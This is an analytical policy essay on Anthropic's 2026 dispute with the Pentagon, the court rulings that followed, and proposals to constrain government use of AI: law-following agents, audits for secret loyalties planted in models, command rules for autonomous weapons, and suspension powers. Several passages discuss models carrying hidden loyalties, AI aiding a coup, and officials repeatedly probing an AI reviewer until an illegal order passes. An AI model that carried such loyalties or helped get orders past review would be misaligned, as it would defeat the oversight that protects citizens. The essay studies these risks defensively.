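Companies can refuse to help a government, just as soldiers and officials can. A state that buys its AI from private companies needs their cooperation. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department responded by declaring the company a risk to national security. One federal court found this illegal, and another upheld it under a different law.

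### The demand and the refusal

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who heard one of the two cases, set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let military users do things it forbade ordinary customers, such as offensive cyber operations, but its terms for the military had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

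Those terms existed only in a contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon began discussing whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI platform. It told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous killing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks. He wrote that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. As the supplier, Anthropic is well placed to judge whether Claude is reliable, but it has no special authority on the political question of whether surveillance law is too weak.

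On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. The second threat treated Anthropic as too important to do without, which is hard to reconcile with declaring it too dangerous to use.

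Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following day, Michael wrote to Amodei about the draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here". Anthropic sued on 9 March.

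Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. It was asking a court for help, so it had reason to give a high figure, but if the estimate is even roughly right, the penalty was at least ten times the maximum value of the contract. The measures also affected work unrelated to defence. For example, one of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

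### Two statutes, two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws that let the government exclude a supplier. The older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2010, when Congress was worried about attacks on the military's computer systems. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). According to Lawfare, a legal publication, only one use of these powers had been publicly reported before the dispute.

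Anthropic had to sue in two places. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company excluded under FASCSA can petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic brought its challenge under § 3252 in Lin's court in San Francisco.

| | § 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | A person |
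| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Contracts affected | Those involving the military's national security systems | Potentially all federal contracts |
| Does the law require a bad motive? | Yes, according to the California court | No, according to the D.C. Circuit |
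| Result | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) |

Both definitions begin with sabotage and malice and end with a broader phrase. The D.C. case depended largely on whether "manipulate" also implies malice or applies to any supplier that can change how its product behaves.

### The California ruling

The government first argued, in a four-page memo by Michael, that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war. Anthropic provided evidence that it could not access a model once the military had installed it, and the government did not rebut this. It argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with future models before delivering them.

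*Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026) paraphrases the arguments from the hearing on 30 July. The government's lawyer, James Harlow, said that the army can take a rifle apart to check that it meets its specifications, but nobody can inspect a frontier model that way. He argued that each new version might contain a hidden restriction, so the Pentagon has to trust the company that makes the model.

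This fear is reasonable, since a company's executives could give a model a secret loyalty. But it applies to every frontier developer, as Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, pointed out. He added that a real saboteur would promise the government anything and would hardly draw attention to himself by arguing publicly about the contract.

The government therefore needed evidence about Anthropic in particular. It said that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, and that Claude had once refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Lin found both pieces of evidence weak. Amodei had told the Pentagon that he did not object to the operation. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

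Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and the Fifth by denying it a hearing beforehand. She also ruled that the designation went beyond what § 3252 allows. She relied partly on Michael's memo, which counted Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason to distrust it. She noted that the government had kept discussing collaboration with Anthropic on its newer Mythos model, which made little sense if officials believed the company was a saboteur.

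At the hearing, Lin had asked what would happen if the government dropped every defence contractor that had ever criticised the president, saying it could no longer trust them. Harlow would not call this unconstitutional and said, in Parloff's paraphrase, that it would depend on the facts. If the government could treat criticism as a reason for distrust, and then penalise contractors it distrusted, no contractor could safely object to anything.

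Lin gave Anthropic only part of what it wanted. She rejected its claim that the president had violated the separation of powers. Her ruling also leaves the Pentagon free to use another supplier and, as MeriTalk reports, to end its relationship with Anthropic by lawful means.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The appeals court had been less sympathetic from the start, and in April the panel refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military AI during a war.

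In September Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the designation in case No. 26-1049. Katsas wrote that they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude not to do certain things, and the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would train Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary and permitted by contract.

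According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The majority relied on the same two incidents that Lin had found unpersuasive. It also decided that Anthropic had received a fair chance to respond, although that chance came only after the designation took effect.

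Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading FASCSA as requiring malice, just as § 3252 does. In her view, the government cannot exclude a company for "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

The two rulings are compatible on the meaning of the statutes. The D.C. majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, since Congress had worded the two laws differently. The rulings are much harder to reconcile on free speech. Both courts accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and that the government had then acted against it. Lin concluded that the government acted because of the speech, while the D.C. majority concluded that it acted because of the failed contract talks.

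Timing alone can't settle this, because the refusal and the publicity came at almost the same time. Lin pointed out that Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without worrying anyone. But the Pentagon's demand to remove them was new, so Anthropic's refusal was too. The scope of the February announcements is better evidence for her view. They would forbid a caterer that supplies an army base from using Claude to write its menus, which would do nothing to protect a weapons system. Harlow conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to impose such a broad boycott. But the D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower designation, for which a security reason is more plausible.

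Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) criticizes the D.C. ruling. The law firm asks whether the government could now designate a logistics company that refuses to send its employees into a war zone without adequate protection, or a cloud provider that threatens to cut off service over an unpaid bill. The ruling could also count against developers who build legal limits into their models, since a model that refuses illegal orders is designed to sometimes refuse the military.

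For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. Other federal agencies can still use it. The ban's practical reach remains uncertain. In mid-October, Steptoe noted that the department had not posted the formal order needed to apply the ban broadly.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026). Such requests seldom succeed, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one has a better chance than usual because one judge dissented and the California court reached a conflicting result.

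### What rival developers accepted

In January, Hegseth ordered the department to include permission for "any lawful use" in every contract for AI services, so rivals that wanted the work would have to accept the term Anthropic rejected. In February, he told Amodei that many other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement also prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. As described, these terms resemble what Anthropic had asked for, but a ban that follows existing law changes whenever the law changes or government lawyers reinterpret it. Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even where the law allowed more.

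In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". OpenAI had just taken Anthropic's customer, so his opinion needs support from the contract. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic, but their employers kept doing business with the Pentagon.

Competition between developers protects citizens from a company that abuses its power, because they can turn to another. But it also helps a government get around a company that refuses an abusive request. Under joint authority, where every party must approve, one honest party can stop an abuse by refusing, whereas the Pentagon needed only one willing supplier. Anthropic could have blocked the Pentagon only if its rivals had also refused, or if no other model had been good enough to replace Claude.

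The government's interest in Mythos suggests that a technical lead does give a company some bargaining power. In April, a few weeks after the designation, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on the model, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using it. However, a company the state cannot replace is also the kind that Cotra fears could overpower it.

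### Who should decide?

The government has a strong democratic argument. Voters choose the president, who appoints the defence secretary, and Congress writes the laws that both must follow, but nobody elected Amodei. A company that can forbid the use of its AI for surveillance could also forbid its use in defending an ally, perhaps because its chief executive disapproved of the war or its investors had money in the enemy's country. Amodei accepts part of this argument. In his February statement he wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

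Michael claimed in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had suggested the Pentagon could call them in real time to request an exception to one of the two limits. If he described the offer accurately, officers might have had to call a private company for permission in the middle of an attack. The D.C. majority had a related fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation (quoted in Military Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

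The opposing argument is that a promise to stay within the law may not give much protection. The government's own lawyers make the first decision about what is "lawful", often in secret, and courts may not review a classified programme for years, if at all. The law also has gaps, and agencies can already buy phone-location data from brokers. The promise does little where the law is out of date, and it is least useful under a government that is trying to escape legal limits.

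These two principles conflict less than they seem to. Elected officials can decide how the army fights without being able to force any particular company to take part, just as they can't force a pacifist to make rifles. If the Pentagon dislikes a supplier's terms, it can buy elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier, and Anthropic never disputed its right to do so. The democratic argument supports ending the contract, but not ruining the company for refusing to sign. If a state can ruin any supplier that refuses, few will refuse, even when it asks for something terrible.

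The government's best reply is that the designation was a precaution rather than a penalty. If Claude might fail in battle, other contractors should not build it into weapons either, and ending Anthropic's own contract would not stop them. This argument would justify a narrow exclusion from military systems, but not the ban on unrelated business that Hegseth announced or a threat to seize the right to use the same supposedly dangerous product.

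The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, supported Anthropic in court by joining the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). But it argues that people's privacy should not depend on a company's choice. Anthropic gave up most of its military restrictions during the negotiations, and new managers could give up the remaining two. Anthropic's limit on surveillance also protects only Americans. A law would be more durable and would bind every supplier, which is the purpose of bills to write the two limits into statute.

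### How much a refusal can achieve

Anthropic showed that a large AI company can refuse its government and stay in business. It kept its two limits, and the government did not carry out its threat to use the Defense Production Act. The refusal also started a public debate over what had been a contract negotiation, much as the resignations under Nixon turned a dismissal into a scandal.

But Anthropic's refusal did not deprive the Pentagon of powerful AI. No one can tell whether it prevented an abuse, because the dispute was over what the Pentagon would be allowed to do in future, not over a known surveillance programme. And since Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, a government willing to break the contract secretly might not have needed the company's permission.

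Anthropic's resistance also depended on the courts. Lin suspended the measures on 26 March, less than four weeks after they began, and the government obeyed enough that most agencies kept working with the company. Without her order, customers might have left so quickly that winning the case later would have made little difference. A company's refusal is therefore a poor substitute for the rule of law, and would be weakest after an executive coup, when people would need it most.

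One case says little about how other companies would behave. Anthropic was rich enough to fight two lawsuits at once, and it had built its reputation on AI safety, so giving in would have hurt it more than most companies. A start-up with one big government customer might have agreed immediately. We also hear only about refusals that become public. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, but nobody knows how many companies have since accepted terms they would once have rejected.

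The Anthropic case is even weaker evidence about other countries. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work, and a Chinese developer that refused could not expect an independent judge to protect it. European companies have better courts, but their governments could still favour a more obliging supplier.

The full D.C. Circuit's decision on rehearing would affect the next company that refuses more than it would affect Anthropic. If the September ruling stands, an American developer will know that open and honest restrictions can get it excluded from military work even if no one suspects it of bad intent. It could then accept any lawful use, stay out of government work, or keep its restrictions secret, which would create the hidden guardrails the Pentagon says it fears.

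## Rules for what governments may do with AI

A supplier's refusal stops a government only if no other supplier will do the work. A rule that bound the government itself would apply whichever company won the contract. Developers can build such rules into the AI, armies can put them into the chain of command, and legislatures can write them into law. All these rules depend on somebody the government does not fully control, and they would usually fail because of that dependence.

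### AI that refuses illegal orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) considers AI agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. It argues that such agents in government should serve their superiors only within the law. It calls an agent without this limit an "AI henchman", since it would obey the law only when breaking it might get its superior into trouble.

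Human officials have more reason to hesitate than AI systems do, because they can be imprisoned or sued. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of an imaginary American prison, where a prisoner who needs daily medicine to save his eyesight insults a guard. The warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine, which permanently harms the prisoner's sight. The prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, he could sue nobody. The relevant civil rights law covers only a "person", which excludes the AI. The medical staff would not be liable because the AI deceived them, and the state in the example is immune.

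*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the law of agency has always assumed that people who act for others keep their own duty to obey the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) extend this principle to AI in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*. They want governments to verify that an AI agent will obey the law even when its superiors tell it not to. Congress could bar agencies from using agents that fail this test, much as the FBI and the army turn away people with certain criminal records. Courts could cancel decisions made by agents that would break the law on orders. Chip makers could design chips that run only certified agents, and Congress could require the government to use them.

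Lawmakers would still have to choose which laws the agents must follow. Refusing to commit murder or violate the constitution matters far more than refusing to jaywalk, and O'Keefe and colleagues think obeying every law might be too burdensome. Existing law may also permit too much. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when people do them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. For example, a detective may legally follow one suspect down a street, but the legislature may never have considered software that follows everyone. Many offences also require intent, which is hard to establish for a machine.

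Law-following AI would therefore block abuses that are already illegal. It would do little against a government with enough votes to legalise them.

### When the law is unclear

An AI agent could rely on its own reading of an unclear law, but it might reach a bizarre conclusion and then act on it in thousands of cases. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule. The agent would have to ignore anything that affects the verdict but not what is legal, such as a judge who takes bribes or a president who might grant a pardon. Predicting rulings would also give little guidance on the many rules that bind the executive branch but are unlikely to come before a court.

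In the United States, the president can interpret the law for the whole executive branch, and normally does so through his own lawyers at the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require AI agents to reject such an interpretation. If it couldn't, a president could get around a rule that AI agents must refuse illegal orders by having the office declare his order legal.

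Making the government's AI agents follow the courts creates a different danger, because one district judge with unusual views could change the behaviour of every agent at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a panel of district judges, drawn at random from around the country, should be the first to hear disputes over what the agents may do.

Davidson and colleagues worry that judges could use an AI system's deference to them to stage a coup. They suggest that the system could instead predict what the judges would say if they were sane and acting in good faith. This is safer but vaguer, because someone has to define good faith. Davidson and colleagues are more confident about testing models before deployment on an enormous range of difficult cases, including absurd ones.

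### What developers tell their models

A model specification describes how a model should behave, and the developer trains the model to follow it. It can forbid things that the law allows. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, forbids Claude, without exception, from helping any person or group, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. Claude should refuse such requests as a soldier or official might. In less flagrant cases, Claude has to judge whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether elections and courts can still restrain them, and whether they are acting openly.

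OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, rules out using its models for persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode participation in civic life.

A leader can dismantle a democracy through steps that are each legal, so law-following AI leaves a gap that these documents can cover. It is hard to recognise what the steps add up to. Davidson and colleagues note that some preparations for a coup look just like lobbying, and that a pattern may emerge only over many conversations. They want developers to keep records of how people use their models and review them later, taking each user's job into account. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, so someone inside the government would have to review that use.

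A developer can also make exceptions to its own rules. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-use Claude models, and the company says some specialised models do not fully fit it. Staff who retrain a model for a particular purpose can weaken its limits, deliberately or by accident. The D.C. Circuit's ruling in the Anthropic case may discourage developers from setting such limits.

### Command and procurement

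Rules on how autonomous weapons are commanded would limit how much force one person can direct, regardless of what the AI has learned to refuse. The table lists rules that Davidson and colleagues suggest for these weapons, with an obvious way each could fail.

| Rule | What it would block | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Different officers each command a small group of weapons | One person directing a large force without human subordinates | The leader dismisses officers who refuse |
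| Several people must approve orders to a large group, and a court may veto them | A coup ordered by one commander | The approvers all owe their jobs to the same leader |
| Autonomous weapons may not fire on citizens at home | Machines crushing a protest | The leader claims the protesters are foreign invaders |
| People can shut the weapons down remotely through a hard-coded switch | A coup by secretly loyal machines | The plotters seize the switch first |
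| The army buys from several suppliers | Tampering by one supplier | The suppliers all rely on the same AI model |

Approval takes time, which an army under attack may not have. Davidson and colleagues suggest requiring more people to approve larger changes in objectives. One officer could then order a drone group to shoot down incoming missiles, while an order to surround the parliament would need approval from many people.

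Davidson and colleagues want the army to use AI models from several developers as well as drones from several makers, because the makers might all use the same company's model to design and pilot their drones. Even then, a single fleet that had been tampered with might be enough to seize the capital if the others stayed in their hangars.

Buyers also need a way to find secret loyalties. Davidson and colleagues recommend independent audits with access to a model's internal workings, its training data, and preferably the training code and its change history. Someone planting a loyalty may have to use unusual techniques, which are easier to spot in the code than in the finished model. If a company refuses outsiders full access, its own staff could carry out the deeper audit, though they would be poorly placed to expose their chief executive.

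Developers could also make tampering harder by dividing the work among separate teams and having several people review all the code. They could take a digital fingerprint of a model after training and store copies in different places. A changed fingerprint would reveal later tampering, but not a loyalty planted during training.

Davidson and colleagues want a designated team to try to plant a secret loyalty under realistic conditions. This would give buyers some evidence of how well the audits work. If auditors missed half of the planted loyalties, a defence ministry would have good reason not to trust an audit that found none.

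### Limits already in force

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest legal bans on state uses of AI. Since February 2025 it has prohibited social scoring, using profiling alone to predict that somebody will commit a crime, and building facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet. Police may not use live facial recognition in public except for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim or preventing a terrorist attack, and they normally need approval from a judge or an independent authority first.

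The ban does not cover running recorded footage through the same software later, although the Act sets conditions for doing so. In March 2025, Hungary's parliament passed a law that let police ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Critics argued that this broke the Act, but whether it did depends partly on how quickly police process the pictures. The Act also lets each country decide whether to fine its own public authorities for breaking the rules.

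A larger gap is that the Act does not apply to AI that a government uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company operates it. The Act does apply if police later use the same system against ordinary crime. The EU's highest court has held, in cases about phone records, that a government cannot escape EU law just by invoking national security. But the government invokes it first, and a court may take years to reject the claim.

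The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Governments that join must protect human rights and democratic processes when public authorities use AI. The treaty does not cover national defence, and it lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security, provided they respect international law and democratic institutions. Critics can cite that condition, but the treaty creates no court to enforce it.

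In the United States, the main rules come from the executive branch itself. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the phrase has never been clearly defined. A coup leader who personally ordered an attack would arguably be exercising human judgment, so the directive guards against malfunctioning weapons better than against malicious commanders.

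An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office encourages civilian agencies to adopt AI faster but sets conditions for "high-impact" uses, such as testing before deployment and a way for people to appeal. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) cites a federal inventory of 3,611 AI uses, of which 445 are high-impact. The conditions do not cover national security systems, and agencies can waive them. A president could withdraw both the directive and the memorandum without asking Congress.

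American agencies can also avoid one of the main constitutional limits on surveillance by buying data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past location records from a phone company. Some agencies have taken the view that the ruling does not cover records anyone can buy. A bill to close the gap, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, passed the House of Representatives in April 2024 but died in the Senate. It would have stopped agencies from buying sensitive records they would otherwise need a court order to get, but not from analysing what people post publicly.

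China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 applies to state bodies too, but it lets them process personal data to carry out their legal duties. No independent court can rule that the Communist Party has defined those duties too broadly.

### The 2027 defence bill

Congress could turn some of the Pentagon's rules into law through the annual defence authorisation act. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would make the directive's review process law. Operators would have to be able to supervise autonomous weapons and stop them, and the military would keep records of how the weapons selected their targets. Those records could help an investigator or a court after an abuse, if the military handed them over. The draft would also set up a register of failures and near misses.

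The committee's text prohibits the use of AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It doesn't prohibit the use of AI to choose nuclear targets, but a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. The committee's text is also less specific about domestic surveillance than other Democratic proposals, although domestic surveillance is one of the two uses Anthropic refused to allow. The Pentagon office that would test the weapons faces a proposed budget cut of two thirds.

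MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reports that the draft also authorises a separate combatant command for autonomous systems. A separate command might improve training and expertise, but it would move towards placing autonomous forces under one commander, which Davidson and colleagues warn against.

The bill's progress has been slow. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon. On 14 July, a Senate motion to begin debate received 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed, after Democrats objected to the president's military actions involving Iran and to the overall level of spending. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. The House version would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities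 across the Defense Department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

In October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged legislators to include strong limits in the final act. The act's text was still unsettled at the start of December, and Lau and colleagues reported that members were circulating new language on chip exports to China. It is therefore uncertain whether the Senate committee's rules on military AI will survive.

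### Inspectors, courts, whistleblowers and legislators

*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) explains how AI could weaken the people who enforce such rules. The public learned about the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib because soldiers spoke up. AI systems that handle government secrets will be built to keep them, so officials might give their most controversial work to AI. AI could also finish an illegal operation before a judge could stop it, and make it hard to prove that the government was responsible for, say, hacking an opposition politician.

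One possible remedy is to have the AI report abuses itself. Davidson and colleagues suggest that AI systems could alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup, and O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter ask whether government systems could report automatically to Congress. The choice of recipient would matter, because an alert sent only to the agency's own leadership would warn the plotters, while a false alarm sent too widely could reveal a legitimate secret operation.

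Human whistleblowers in the US government have lost some protection. Rules introduced in 2026 let the government move career officials in policy jobs into posts where it can dismiss them at will, without the usual right of appeal. Officials who fear dismissal are less likely to report abuses.

Inspectors general, who investigate agencies from within, are vulnerable too. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them without giving Congress the notice the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from removal by the president. Congress would therefore struggle to create an AI inspectorate inside the executive branch that could safely defy the president. A body that answers to Congress, such as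 the Government Accountability Office, would be harder for the president to control, but it would still need access to agencies' systems.

Courts need to know what an AI system did before they can rule on it. Caputo proposes that agencies keep a file for each system they use in official decisions, recording its purpose, test results and versions. An update that effectively changed the agency's rules would need the same public procedure as a change to the rules themselves. If a new model turned down disability claims that the old one would have accepted, the agency couldn't treat the change as routine maintenance. Judges would give more weight to decisions from systems that had passed a proper audit. This could work well for benefits and permits, but much less well for classified surveillance, where the people affected may never learn that they have a case.

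Caputo also expects AI to help courts and legislators with oversight, because they could use it to examine records too long and technical for them to check today. Congress has few technical experts of its own, having closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. In November 2026, House members from both parties formed an AI caucus, which has more than two dozen members and plans to help investigate serious malfunctions. But a caucus has no power to demand documents. A special panel on AI might have that power, but some incoming committee leaders have reportedly lobbied against one because it would take over part of their work.

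### Leaders who change the rules

A leader determined to seize power could repeal these rules or ignore them. Davidson and colleagues accept this, but think safeguards would still considerably reduce the risk, because many people who might seize power would do so only if an easy opportunity arose, and safeguards could prevent that. This is plausible, although nobody knows how many potential coup leaders are opportunists. The argument also suggests that even a removable rule has some value if removing it is slow and conspicuous. A president can cancel a directive with a signature, but repealing a statute takes a public vote in both houses of Congress.

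Davidson and colleagues also argue that a government cannot rewrite its suppliers' terms of service on its own. The Anthropic case makes this less reassuring, because the Pentagon could still punish the supplier. Their argument that other powerful people would resist is stronger, because legislators, judges and rival companies would lose influence if one person controlled the most capable AI. They also hope leaders will support safeguards while nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power, but that incentive will weaken as soon as one group has a clear lead.

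Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, raises a different problem, in which a new government keeps the safeguards and learns to exploit them. Because AI models make unpredictable mistakes, agencies add fixed criteria, required reasons and records. Together these form what Peterson calls the "alignment surface", the boundary between actions that pass review and actions that raise an alarm. Overseers need this boundary to be stable so that they can spot violations, but a stable boundary is also easier for an insider to learn.

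He gives the example of a leader who wants to turn a regulatory agency against political opponents. With human staff, many officials would have to cooperate. If an AI system reviews the cases, a few officials can keep revising a submission until it passes. Suppose each new wording of an improper order has an independent 5 per cent chance of getting through. The officials would then have a 14 per cent chance of succeeding within three attempts and a 92 per cent chance within fifty.

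Peterson's mathematical model has three stages. A government sets up safeguards, agencies adopt AI under pressure to become more efficient, and a new government, which may be autocratic, inherits the system. At first, clearer rules and better records reduce the danger by deterring blatant violations. Once those are too risky to attempt, further standardising the system and making it easier to audit can increase the danger, because this mainly helps insiders find abuses that look legal. Later democratic governments may also depend too heavily on the system to scale it back.

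The model shows that this could happen, given its assumptions, but not how often. Peterson wants governments to keep audits and clear procedures. He wants designers to keep abuses visible to overseers while making it harder for insiders to learn what will pass review.

His argument also applies to law-following AI, since officials could privately test thousands of versions of an illegal order until the system accepted one. Publishing a model's specification, which Davidson and colleagues recommend, would help citizens check it but also help officials plan these attempts. A partial answer is to limit resubmissions and automatically send every refusal to a court or legislature. An official who received 49 refusals before an approval would then have left evidence of their intent that they couldn't delete.

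## Institutions that divide control among state, companies and public

A record of an official's refused orders protects people only if someone outside the government can read it and act on it. Legal limits on AI therefore need institutions to enforce them, and the designers of those institutions must decide who builds the AI, who may use it, who can stop it, and what happens if the government or the company acts badly. American lawmakers have drafted some of the most detailed proposals, partly in response to a Commerce Department order to Anthropic in June 2026.

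### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The Commerce Department's order of 12 June barred only foreign nationals from using Fable 5, but a company can hardly check every user's citizenship in 90 minutes. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, points out that the order in practice required Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public altogether. Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, writes that two models went offline after the government concluded that their safeguards could not prevent catastrophic cyber incidents.

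Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, criticises this episode for giving Anthropic no due process. He objects that the government had to improvise, using powers that nobody had designed for frontier AI and that may not have covered the case. Export-control law also exempts most decisions from the usual rules for challenging an agency in court, so Anthropic had little chance to contest the government's account of the danger. Bullock does not claim that the order was wrong. That depends on how serious the vulnerability behind it was, which people dispute.

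Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, similarly complains that the government had no defined threshold of risk and no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. Both men want Congress to write a procedure before the next emergency.

### Licensed auditors and a power to suspend

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. Congress on 23 July. Under the bill, companies would still build models and choose their customers. Private auditors would inspect the largest companies, and the commerce secretary could suspend a model.

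The strictest auditing rules would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire an auditor licensed by a new under secretary of commerce. The auditor could see unredacted records and would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months, so the company could not hide a bad result. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary.

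Auditors who depend on their clients for income have a reason to be lenient. Bullock expects auditors under a similar Illinois law to compete to cause their clients the least trouble, which would undermine the law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois has no licensing system for auditors. The FRONTIER Act would require the under secretary to revoke an auditor's licence if models it had verified turned out to be unsafe, unless the auditor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy.

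The bill shields auditors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so licensing would be the main way to discipline them. This would give the under secretary great influence over them. The bill's licensing criteria require independence from the AI industry but do not mention independence from the government. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary, and the president can dismiss the commerce secretary. An administration that wanted a clean report for a friendly company could therefore try to license lenient auditors and find fault with strict ones.

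The power to suspend is broader than an ordinary product recall because it covers development and internal use as well as sales. A company could not escape it by keeping a dangerous model to itself, as a company does in one of Cotra's scenarios. To use the power, the secretary would have to find an imminent risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The risk must also take one of a few forms, such as help with a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control.

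An order would go through two stages. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts at most 45 days. The company gets advance notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The company can also demand a hearing, where the secretary must justify the order. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs new findings. Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days.

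If this law had been in force in June, the department could still have acted within hours. But it would have needed to identify a catastrophe of the required size, and a provisional order served on 12 June would have lapsed by 27 July. Anthropic could have seen the evidence and disputed how serious the vulnerability was.

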